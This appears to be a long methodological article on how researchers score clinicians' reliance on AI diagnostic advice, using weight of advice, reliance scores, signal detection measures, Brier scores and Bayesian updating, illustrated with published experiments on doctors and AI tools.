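A 2022 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues combined 129 data sets from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), meaning that people moved 39% of the way to the advice on average. The average was 0.48 when participants had reason to think the advice was good and 0.32 when they had reason to think it was poor. Participants' age and gender made no detectable difference.

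The figure is a weak benchmark for a clinical study. Chance differences between samples explained less than 1% of the variation in the results, so nearly all of it came from real differences between experiments and between conditions within them. Some studies with low weights also appear to have gone unpublished, and researchers usually replace negative weights with 0, which raises the average.

Clinicians' average weights have fallen both above and below it. The GPs averaged 0.54. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative-care clinicians to estimate the chance that each of five patients with advanced cancer would survive another two weeks. All of them received the same advice from a prognostic algorithm, but the researchers told half of them that it came from another clinician. The average weight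 was 0.44 among those told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.31 among those told it came from a clinician. Because the labels were assigned at random, any revisions that clinicians would have made without advice should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the two weights is more trustworthy than either weight alone. The difference remained when Bruun and colleagues sorted the weights into five bands and compared the groups again, in case the averages were misleading.

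The distance between the advice and the initial answer also affects how much weight people give the advice. Early experiments sorted advice into near, medium and far, and found that people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own view. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, measured distance more finely. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals, and a computer generated advice between 5% and 75% above or below each student's initial answer. The weight was low for the nearest advice, rose steeply as the gap widened, and then slowly declined. A second experiment, on the calories in various foods, produced the same curve.

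The low weight for near advice came from students who kept their initial answer. They did this about 80% of the time when the advice was closest, presumably because they saw no difference worth correcting. Himmelstein and Budescu applied their model to these experiments and also concluded that nearby advice had a low average weight because people declined it more often.

The weight given to advice can fall even as people move further towards it. In both of these experiments, students moved further in absolute terms as the advice became more distant, though not always in proportion to the gap. The GPs did the same. This is reassuring, because in an earlier study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, experienced GPs said they ignored the calculator when it conflicted with their own judgement.

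The distance between a clinician's initial answer and the AI's can distort comparisons between groups of clinicians. Trainees' initial answers will often be further from an accurate AI's than specialists' are, so the two groups may have different average weights even if they would respond identically to advice at any given distance. Researchers can check for this by plotting movement against distance for each group, or by including distance in the statistical model.

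### Advice that changes confidence and not the answer

A clinician who estimates a 40% chance of disease and then sees advice of 42% will probably stay at 40%, which gives a weight of 0. But she may be much surer of her estimate than before, and so less inclined to order another test or ask a colleague.

Schultze and colleagues found this pattern in their students, who rated their confidence before and after each piece of advice. Confidence rose most when the advice was closest to their initial answer, which was also when they were least likely to change it. In the first experiment, confidence no longer rose once the advice was 35% to 40% away from the initial answer.

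The GP experiment instead measured confidence by asking GPs to give, with each estimate, the narrowest range they were almost certain contained the true value. After they saw the calculator's figure, the average width of that range fell from 18.5 points to 16.0. GPs narrowed the range in 41% of responses, left it alone in 42% and widened it in 17%. They narrowed it more when the calculator's figure was close to their own. The weight of advice doesn't measure these changes in confidence, and it is undefined when the calculator's figure is identical to the GP's first estimate.

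Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, propose a score they call the influence of advice. It compares the probabilities a person assigns to each possible answer before and after the advice, so it measures changes in confidence as well as in the best guess. They found that when a good advisor largely agreed with someone, the person's estimate hardly moved or improved, but their confidence rose significantly. The extra confidence can do harm because people tend to be overconfident already.

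Such a score requires a longer questionnaire, since clinicians must describe a spread of possibilities twice for every case. Asking for a range, as Pálfi and colleagues did, is quicker and is enough to detect the main effect. Either way, the study needs a group that answers twice without advice.

### Explanations and forecasts of a heart attack

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used the weight of advice to test whether explaining an AI's forecast makes health workers more likely to follow it. They recruited 31 people online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read two patients' medical histories and estimated, from 0 to 100%, each patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw the forecast of a neural network called Doctor AI and estimated again.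 With only one of the two patients, the forecast came with an explanation, which highlighted the past diagnoses that had influenced it most and the diagnoses the patient lacked that would have changed it.

The median weight was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002), so at least half of the participants did not change their answer when they saw the forecast alone. The explanation made no detectable difference to how much their confidence changed, to their stated trust in the system or to their intention to use it. Many participants disliked the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that the decision took longer.

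The size of the weights is hard to interpret because Doctor AI gave a yes-or-no forecast, and the researchers scored every "yes" as advice of 100%. A nurse may have read it as something weaker, such as "this patient is at high risk". If she took it to mean 80% and raised her own estimate from 60% to 72%, her weight would be 0.6, but the researchers' scoring would make it 0.3. One participant complained that the system gave no figure for how likely the heart attack was, although participants had to give one themselves.

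Panigutti and colleagues' scoring has several of the faults described above. They dropped two people whose initial estimate was 100% because their weights were undefined. They also used absolute values in the formula, so a participant who moved away from the forecast, from 60% to 50%, would have received a weight of 0.25, the same as one who moved from 60% to 70%. A log-odds version can't be calculated when the advice is 100%.

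Most of these problems affect both conditions, so they cast more doubt on the figures of 0.31 and 0 than on the difference between them. But the difference rests on only one decision per person in each condition. The researchers also randomised the order in which participants used the two versions, but they do not report rotating which patient went with which version, so a difference between the patients could account for part of the result.

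The forecast was also correct every time, because the researchers had chosen only patients whose heart attack the system had predicted. The experiment suggests that an explanation made health workers more willing to move their answers towards the forecast, but it can't show whether the same explanation would have moved them as far towards a false alarm.

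## Scoring diagnostic advice-taking against the correct diagnosis

When a clinician changes her diagnosis to match the AI's, the new diagnosis may be right or wrong. To find out which, researchers compare her initial answer, the AI's advice and her final answer with the reference standard. Each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations.

### Two hundred readings

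Suppose that clinicians read 200 scans, choosing between "disease" and "no disease". They answer alone, see the AI's advice and answer again.

| Initial answer | AI advice | Readings | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Clinicians and AI disagreed in the 60 readings of the middle two rows. Küper and colleagues summarise such readings with two scores that they take from Schemmer and colleagues:

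relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong initial answer and right advice = 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases with a right initial answer and wrong advice = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

The 16 refused corrections are under-reliance, and the 5 abandoned right answers are over-reliance. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both best at 1, but neither is very informative alone. A clinician who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. The ordinary switch rate, 29 of 60 or 48%, counts good and bad switches together.

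The clinicians' accuracy rose from 70% (140 of 200) to 79.5% (159 of 200). The AI alone was right in 80% of cases, so the clinicians would have done slightly better by following every recommendation. They kept 15 correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong, but rejected 16 correct recommendations when their own diagnosis was wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it would have given 90%.

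A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy lower accuracy by the same amount. When one error is much worse than the other, researchers should fill in the table separately for patients with and without the disease.

The table is also harder to interpret when there are more than two possible diagnoses, because a clinician and an AI can then both be wrong but disagree, which is impossible with only two. The clinician may switch from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's, and neither score reflects that she took bad advice.

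### Accepting advice as a detection task

Clinicians who become more willing to switch to the AI's diagnosis will correct more of their own errors but also adopt more of the AI's. Their score for accepting correct advice will rise and their score for rejecting wrong advice will fall, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, measures that ability separately from the willingness to switch.

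Each disagreement with the AI counts as one trial. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is 0.60, the same as relative AI reliance. The false-alarm rate, F, is 0.25, which is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

The theory assumes that advice strikes a clinician as more or less convincing, that right advice is usually more convincing than wrong advice, and that she accepts whatever passes her personal threshold. If convincingness follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong advice, two formulas describe her behaviour:

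discrimination (d′) = z(H) − z(F) = 0.253 − (−0.674) = 0.93

bias (c) = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (0.253 − 0.674) = 0.21

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A discrimination of 0 means clinicians accept wrong advice as often as right advice. A positive bias means they lean towards rejecting advice, and a negative bias towards accepting it.

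*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, tests a prompt intended to reduce automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. If such a prompt halved the number of wrong recommendations that physicians accepted but also halved the number of right ones, it would mostly have made them more sceptical. Only a rise in discrimination would show that they had become better at spotting errors.

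Accuracy can be highest when bias is above or below zero. In the example, the AI was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, so a clinician in doubt should usually follow it. If discrimination stays at 0.93, accuracy is highest when clinicians accept about 89% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice. They would then diagnose 81.6% of the scans correctly, although their relative self-reliance would drop from 0.75 to 0.39. A hospital that tried only to minimise over-reliance would make more wrong diagnoses.

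Neither formula works when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens often with individual clinicians, who may see only two or three cases in which wrong advice contradicts their right answer. A common fix is to add half a case to both the accepted and rejected counts before calculating each rate. It is usually better to estimate discrimination for the whole group with a mixed-effects model.

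### The two rates come from different cases

Relative AI reliance is measured on cases the clinician first got wrong, and relative self-reliance on cases she first got right. She was probably less sure of the cases she got wrong. If she switches whenever she is unsure, she will seem to recognise good advice without having assessed it.

Suppose that, whether the AI is right or wrong, she accepts its answer in 65% of disagreements when she is unsure of her own and in 15% when she is sure. If she was unsure in 36 of the 40 cases she got wrong and in 4 of the 20 she got right, she will on average make 24 good switches and 5 bad ones, the same numbers as in the table. Her discrimination of 0.93 would then reflect how well she can tell when she is likely to be wrong. That skill is useful, but it would not protect her from an AI error in a case where she was unsure.

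Researchers can check for this by recording clinicians' confidence in their initial answers, then comparing switches to the right diagnosis with switches to the wrong one at the same level of confidence. Randomly assigning clinicians right or wrong advice on the same scan also helps, but doesn't fully remove the problem. This is because, when there are only two possible diagnoses, the clinicians who disagree with right advice are always those who misread the scan.

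Difficulty distorts a simpler comparison even more. In the example, final accuracy was 90% when the AI was right (144 of 160) and 37.5% when it was wrong (15 of 40), a gap of 52.5 percentage points. The advice doesn't explain 25 of those points, because the clinicians' initial answers, given before they saw it, were right in 75% of the cases the AI got right and 50% of the cases it got wrong. Right advice then raised accuracy by 15 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 12.5.

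### Right advice against wrong advice

The design of an early experiment removed the first part of that gap. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. The researchers randomised which cases came with inaccurate advice, so hard cases were about as likely as easy ones to have it. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the physicians were told it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

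The 138 radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine performed about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no detectable difference to diagnostic accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it.

These gaps combine the benefit of accurate advice with the harm of inaccurate advice. Gaube and colleagues did not collect initial answers or include a group without advice, so they could not separate the two effects or calculate either reliance score.

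The study also labeled physicians "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate, which described 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all of the inaccurate advice. But each physician saw only two cases with inaccurate advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right by luck, which is close to the actual results. The labels are therefore weak evidence of who is prone to follow bad advice.

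The effect of inaccurate advice differed more clearly between X-rays. It was particularly large in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. A study that gives inaccurate advice on such cases will find more over-reliance than one that gives it on other cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a more recent trial of advice from a chatbot. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. They offered one group ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other group recommendations in which they had inserted errors in three of the six cases.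 Physicians in both groups could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

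Those averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the 14.4-point difference in first-choice diagnoses would be about 29 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

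The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the errors made physicians worse than they would have been alone. Unaided physicians might have scored 85% on first-choice diagnoses, in which case the flawed advice misled those who received it, or 76%, in which case the other group simply had more help. Qazi and colleagues conclude that flawed recommendations degrade performance by inducing automation bias, and the comparison does establish that the quality of the advice mattered, even to trained physicians who were free to ignore it. Measuring over-reliance would also require knowing which correct diagnoses physicians gave up.

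### Dermatologists who rarely switched

In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, relative AI reliance was only 0.10 (139 of 1,384), and relative self-reliance was 0.86 (487 of 569). The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. Following the AI every time would have raised it by about 15 points, because the AI was right in 19 of the 24 cases (79%). The researchers had told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate.

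The detection formulas give a bias of 1.17, which indicates a strong reluctance to accept advice, and a discrimination of −0.22. Taken literally, the negative figure means that dermatologists accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice (14% against 10%). But Küper and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, and on that measure the dermatologists moved further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, by a small but statistically significant amount.

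The scoring may explain part of this conflict. The researchers' cut-offs left a band between 40 and 60 in which every answer counted as wrong. Consider two dermatologists looking at malignant lesions:

- One starts at 25, sees right advice of 80 and moves to 55. She has gone more than halfway to the advice, but she still counts as wrong.
- The other starts at 65, sees wrong advice of 20 and moves to 58. She has gone less than a sixth of the way, but she counts as having abandoned a right answer.

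The middle band can also hide over-reliance. A dermatologist who starts at 50 and follows wrong advice down to 20 counts as wrong both times, so the calculation of relative self-reliance excludes her. But someone who starts at 50 needs only a small move towards right advice to count as corrected. Repeating the analysis with a single cut-off at 50 would show how much the band affects the results. Probability measures avoid the problem because they need no cut-off.

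The weight of advice is also a flawed measure for comparing responses to right and wrong advice, because it depends partly on how far the advice is from the dermatologist's initial answer. Right advice agreed with that answer more often than wrong advice did, so it tended to be nearer.

Dermatologists who trusted the system more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. More experienced dermatologists trusted it less, and through that lower trust they had lower relative AI reliance and higher relative self-reliance. A change in bias toward accepting advice would produce both results. More trust made dermatologists more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, and nothing in these results suggests that it helped them distinguish between the two.

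### When clinicians start with few right answers

A clinician can abandon a correct diagnosis only if she had made one. This limits what readers can learn from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a large study of skin disease that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographs each by typing up to three possible diagnoses. The main analysis covered four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a temporary rash) and a lymphoma of the skin. On average, the AI was right for 9.5 of the 12 photographs.

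The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 33% of the time with it, a gain of 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to the AI's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, also reports that their accuracy "held steady" when the advice was bad.

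Accuracy had little room to fall. If physicians begin with a right diagnosis in 11.5% of cases, wrong advice in 100 cases can spoil only 11 or 12 right answers. Losing a third of those would lower accuracy by only about four points. In most of the other cases, a physician could have replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing accuracy. To show resilience, the researchers would need to report relative self-reliance with the number of cases used to calculate it, and count switches from one wrong diagnosis to another.

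The same study also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They were right 69.7% of the time without AI, and their accuracy fell by 21 points when a wrong answer came with an explanation written by a language model. These results contrast sharply with the physicians', but Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable. The public made an easier two-way choice, while the physicians gave an open-ended diagnosis. The researchers therefore gave 320 medical students the physicians' task. The students appeared to defer to the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience helps.

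Even that comparison depends on a doubtful measure. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would usually meet this definition, with a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) if the AI got two cases wrong and a 69% chance if it got three wrong. The measure thus partly detects people who are poor at the task. This may partly explain why deferential participants had lower initial accuracy.

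The study also varied when physicians saw the AI's output. Some diagnosed each photograph before seeing the output, while others saw the output from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders. The share of deferential physicians was higher when the AI came first, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who saw written explanations. But each of the study's eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to three or four people.

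When a study asks physicians for three diagnoses, researchers should decide beforehand whether adding the AI's suggestion without ranking it first counts as accepting the advice. After seeing the AI's output, physicians included the right diagnosis among their three in about 60% of cases, nearly twice as often as they put it first. Many had apparently added the AI's suggestion without preferring it. This can still affect the patient, because a physician may order the test that confirms a diagnosis she ranked second.

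### Lower trust and wrong advice accepted

In the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations (568 of 680) and half of the wrong ones, though they trusted the wrong ones less. The detection formulas give a discrimination of 0.98 and a bias of −0.49 for these acceptance rates.

The formulas explain how both findings can hold. Participants could tell right from wrong advice to some extent, because wrong advice seemed less convincing on average, and they gave it lower trust ratings. But their threshold for accepting advice was too low for an AI that was wrong slightly more often than not, so they still accepted about half of the wrong recommendations.

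These figures are not directly comparable with those for the dermatologists. They are calculated without initial answers, so someone who accepts a correct recommendation because she had already made the same diagnosis counts as a hit. The dermatologists' figures exclude such cases.

How missing answers are scored also affects the result a little. One of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. When those decisions are excluded, participants accepted 87% of right recommendations and 52% of wrong ones, and discrimination was 1.08, which is higher than with them included. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked that they were nurses or physicians.

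Participants also found out after each case whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost ten points. Both sets of cases began with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In one set, average trust reached 5.4 out of 7 on the fourth case, dropped to 3.6 on the fifth and ended at 3.2. In the other set, trust did not decline steadily. Clinicians in practice rarely get such prompt feedback, so they may take longer to notice that an AI is unreliable.

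### When the reference standard may be wrong

All these scores assume that the researchers know the correct diagnosis, and even a few errors in the reference standard can distort them.

Suppose that the reference standard is wrong in 10% of the disagreements in the 200 readings, regardless of what the clinicians did. Four of the 40 cases in which the AI was actually right are then scored as AI errors, and clinicians accepted the advice in 60% of these. Two of the 20 cases in which the AI was actually wrong are scored as correct advice. Relative AI reliance falls only from 0.60 to 0.58, but relative self-reliance falls from 0.75 to 0.69. Discrimination falls from 0.93 to 0.69, so the clinicians appear considerably worse at judging advice than they are. Relative self-reliance falls more because it is calculated from fewer cases, so the mislabelled ones make up a larger share.

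Errors that the AI shares with the reference standard are a bigger problem. An AI trained on radiologists' readings may learn to miss the same findings they do, and a panel of similar radiologists may then confirm its mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues used cases drafted by a language model, which carries a related risk.

Biopsy or long follow-up, when available, is a better reference standard than a panel's opinion, but doctors tend to biopsy lesions that worry them, so a study restricted to biopsied lesions will contain few that look clearly harmless. Researchers who must use a panel can have its members read each case independently, without seeing the AI's output, and publish how often they disagreed. They can also repeat the scoring on the cases where the panel was unanimous. Those cases are usually easier, so a better score on them may reflect either a more reliable reference standard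 or simpler decisions. Panel members may disagree about treatment even when the diagnosis is certain.

### Wrong advice more common than in practice

Most of these five studies planted wrong advice deliberately, in differing proportions.

| Study | Clinicians | Advice that was wrong | Initial answer before advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | 2 of 8 | No |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Yes |
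| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 in one group | None reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | About 2.5 of 12 | In half of the groups |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 | No |

An experiment's final accuracy applies only to its own mix of right and wrong advice. Suppose that the AI in the 200 readings is wrong in 10% of ordinary cases instead of 20%, and that clinicians behave exactly as before. When the AI is right, their initial answer is right 75% of the time and they accept 60% of its corrections. When it is wrong, they start out right half the time and keep 75% of those answers:

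final accuracy = 0.90 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60) + 0.10 × (0.50 × 0.75) = 84.75%

The AI alone would now be right in 90% of cases. In the experiment, the clinicians' caution made them half a percentage point less accurate than if they had followed the AI every time, and in practice the gap would be more than five points. A hospital can repeat this calculation with its own AI's error rate if researchers report the two reliance scores, along with clinicians' initial accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

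The calculation assumes that clinicians would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which is doubtful. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The initial run of correct suggestions may have made the later errors more persuasive, and an AI that is nearly always right would produce much longer runs.

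Researchers can also make an AI look better than it is. The model that Xu and colleagues used had a balanced accuracy of only 48% on the four main conditions (its average accuracy when each condition counts equally), but the researchers chose photographs so that it was right in about 79% of the cases physicians saw. The 21.5-point gain therefore shows what physicians might achieve with a considerably better model than this one.

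## Calibration and probability judgements in diagnosis

If diagnoses are scored only as right or wrong, a doctor who puts the chance of disease at 51% gets the same score as one who puts it at 99%, even though the first might order another test and the second might start treatment. When clinicians answer in probabilities, researchers can also measure how accurate those probabilities are and whether the AI's advice changed them by the right amount.

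### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" in two ways. A clinician's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients she gives a 20% chance of disease have it. Her reliance on an AI is calibrated if it matches the AI's accuracy. Many papers call this "trust calibration", and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* defines it as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendations.

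A clinician can have well-calibrated probabilities or well-calibrated reliance on AI without having both. Suppose 30% of the patients referred for a scan have the disease. A radiologist who gives every patient a 30% chance and ignores an excellent AI has perfectly calibrated probabilities but relies on the AI far too little. Another radiologist may rightly rely on an AI that is good at separating sick patients from healthy ones, and copy its probabilities. If the AI gives a 90% chance to patients of whom only 70% have the disease, her probabilities will be badly calibrated too.

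### The Brier score

The most common measure of the accuracy of probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. *Mean Bias, Mean Absolute Error, and Brier Score* (Kohn, 2020) gives the example of a 20% estimate, which is off by 0.2 if the event does not happen and by 0.8 if it does. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64.

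Suppose that a doctor sees five patients, one of whom has the disease.

| Probabilities she gives | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20% to all five | 0.16 |
| 10% to all five | 0.17 |
| 40% to all five | 0.20 |
| 50% to the sick patient and one other, 0% to the rest | 0.10 |

If 20% of patients have the disease and a clinician can't tell which ones, she gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by giving each patient a probability of 20%. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. As *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains, the expected score is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so clinicians can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or hedging.

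The probabilities in the last row are also calibrated, since half of the patients given 50% had the disease. They score better because they separate the patients by risk. The Brier score therefore combines calibration with discrimination. To examine calibration alone, researchers need to compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

Researchers can calculate the score before and after advice. The doctor in the earlier example moved from 40% to 60% after seeing advice of 80%. If 80% of such patients have the disease, her expected score improves from 0.32 to 0.20. Adopting the advice in full would have improved it to 0.16. She gained three quarters of the possible improvement by moving halfway, because squaring penalises large errors most. If only 40% of such patients have the disease, the same move worsens her expected score from 0.24 to 0.28.

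### Following an 80%-accurate AI in 80% of cases

A clinician who follows an 80%-accurate AI 80% of the time may still follow it in the wrong cases, so the matching percentages do not show that her reliance is calibrated. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 scans, each with two possible diagnoses, and three radiologists each give the AI's answer on 80 scans.

| Radiologist | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct diagnoses |
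|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Radiologist A rejects only the AI's errors. Radiologist B follows the AI on a random 80% of scans, and Radiologist C accepts every error while rejecting 20 correct answers. B and C would both have done better by always following the AI, which gives 80 correct diagnoses. Following the AI as often as it is right helps only if the clinician has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

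Reliance can also differ greatly between two AIs that are equally accurate. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 members of the public diagnosed fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, using advice from two models. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right in 30 of 60. They had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so the second model favoured dengue.

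Participants switched to the right advice in 55% of the cases where they had started with a wrong answer when using the balanced model, but in only 12% when using the dengue-heavy model. They kept their own right answers against wrong advice 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy model, compared with 58% with the balanced one. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the dengue-heavy model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it even when it was right.

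Some of this apparent under-reliance may have been reasonable. The study was partly about base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a disease is. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but they built the cases from a synthetic dataset with equal numbers of the three diseases. A participant who believed the stated frequencies had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but would have been marked wrong for doing so whenever the case was dengue.

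Carry-over, a known risk in crossover studies, also affected the initial answers here. As participants worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy model, they chose dengue more often even before seeing its advice. Researchers can check for this by testing whether initial answers drift towards the AI's usual answer during a session.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule specifies how far new evidence should change a probability. To apply it to a yes-or-no result, researchers need the test's sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of patients without the disease who test negative. From these they calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, the two ratios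 are:

positive result: 0.80 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 2

negative result: (1 − 0.80) ÷ 0.60 = 1/3

The rule multiplies the odds of disease before the result (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A doctor who puts the probability of disease at 50% before the test starts with odds of 1 to 1. A positive result changes the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and a negative result changes them to 1 to 3, or 25%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients with the disease, 80 test positive, as do 40 out of 100 without it, so 80 of the 120 patients who test positive (67%) have the disease. Of the 80 who test negative, 20 (25%) have it.

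Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of disease and orders a test with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity. A positive result should raise her estimate by 17 points, to 67%, and a negative result should lower it by 25 points, to 25%. If she starts at 10%, a positive result should raise her estimate to only 18%, and a negative one should lower it to about 4%. Anyone who reads a positive result as an 80% chance of disease has confused the test's sensitivity with the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that physicians make this mistake too.

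This benchmark can handle yes-or-no advice without treating "yes" as a probability of 100%, which is what Panigutti and colleagues did in the heart-attack study. Unlike the Brier score, it also does not require researchers to know whether the patient had the disease, only the clinician's two estimates and the accuracy of the advice.

### The same accuracy under two labels

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used the benchmark to test whether doctors treat an AI result differently from a familiar test of equal accuracy. They recruited 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics in late 2025. Each physician read six written cases of women with a possible urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The physician then saw a positive or negative result, chosen at random, and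 made both judgements again.

For 193 physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test strip they use routinely. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted whether a laboratory culture would confirm an infection. The researchers told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. The researchers assigned the dipstick and AI labels at random, so physicians reconsidering their first estimates is unlikely to explain the difference by itself.

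Much of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. Huang and colleagues counted physicians as non-adopters if they changed their probability estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. By this definition, 34.1% were non-adopters of the AI, compared with 6.7% for the dipstick.

Before the experiment, physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%. The figures they then saw for the AI were better, so an inflated opinion of the dipstick does not explain the gap. When asked what they had considered, physicians who expressed scepticism about the tool or called it a black box were less likely to use it, while those who mentioned its accuracy or its additional data were more likely to. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors.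 Adopters tended to work in clinics that used more email consultations and more microscopy, but there was no detectable difference in prescribing quality between adopters and non-adopters.

The two labels may also have differed in how much new information the result added. The researchers described the AI as using the patient's medical history, part of which physicians had already read in the case. To the extent that physicians had allowed for that history in their first estimate, the AI result gave them less new information than its accuracy suggests. That could justify revising the estimate somewhat less for the AI, but it hardly justifies not revising it at all.

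### What the updating coefficients mean

To compare physicians with Bayes' rule, Huang and colleagues fitted an equation to the logarithms of the odds:

log(final odds) = δ × log(initial odds) + β × log(likelihood ratio) + error

The updating coefficient β measures how strongly physicians responded to a result. It is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule, 0 for someone who ignores the result, and above 1 for someone who overreacts. The researchers estimated it separately for positive and negative results. The table converts their estimates into probabilities for a physician who starts at 50%.

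| Result | Updating coefficient | 50% becomes | Bayes' rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive dipstick | 1.07 | 68% | 67% |
| Negative dipstick | 1.12 | 23% | 25% |
| Positive AI | 0.87 | 65% | 67% |
| Negative AI | 0.55 | 35% | 25% |

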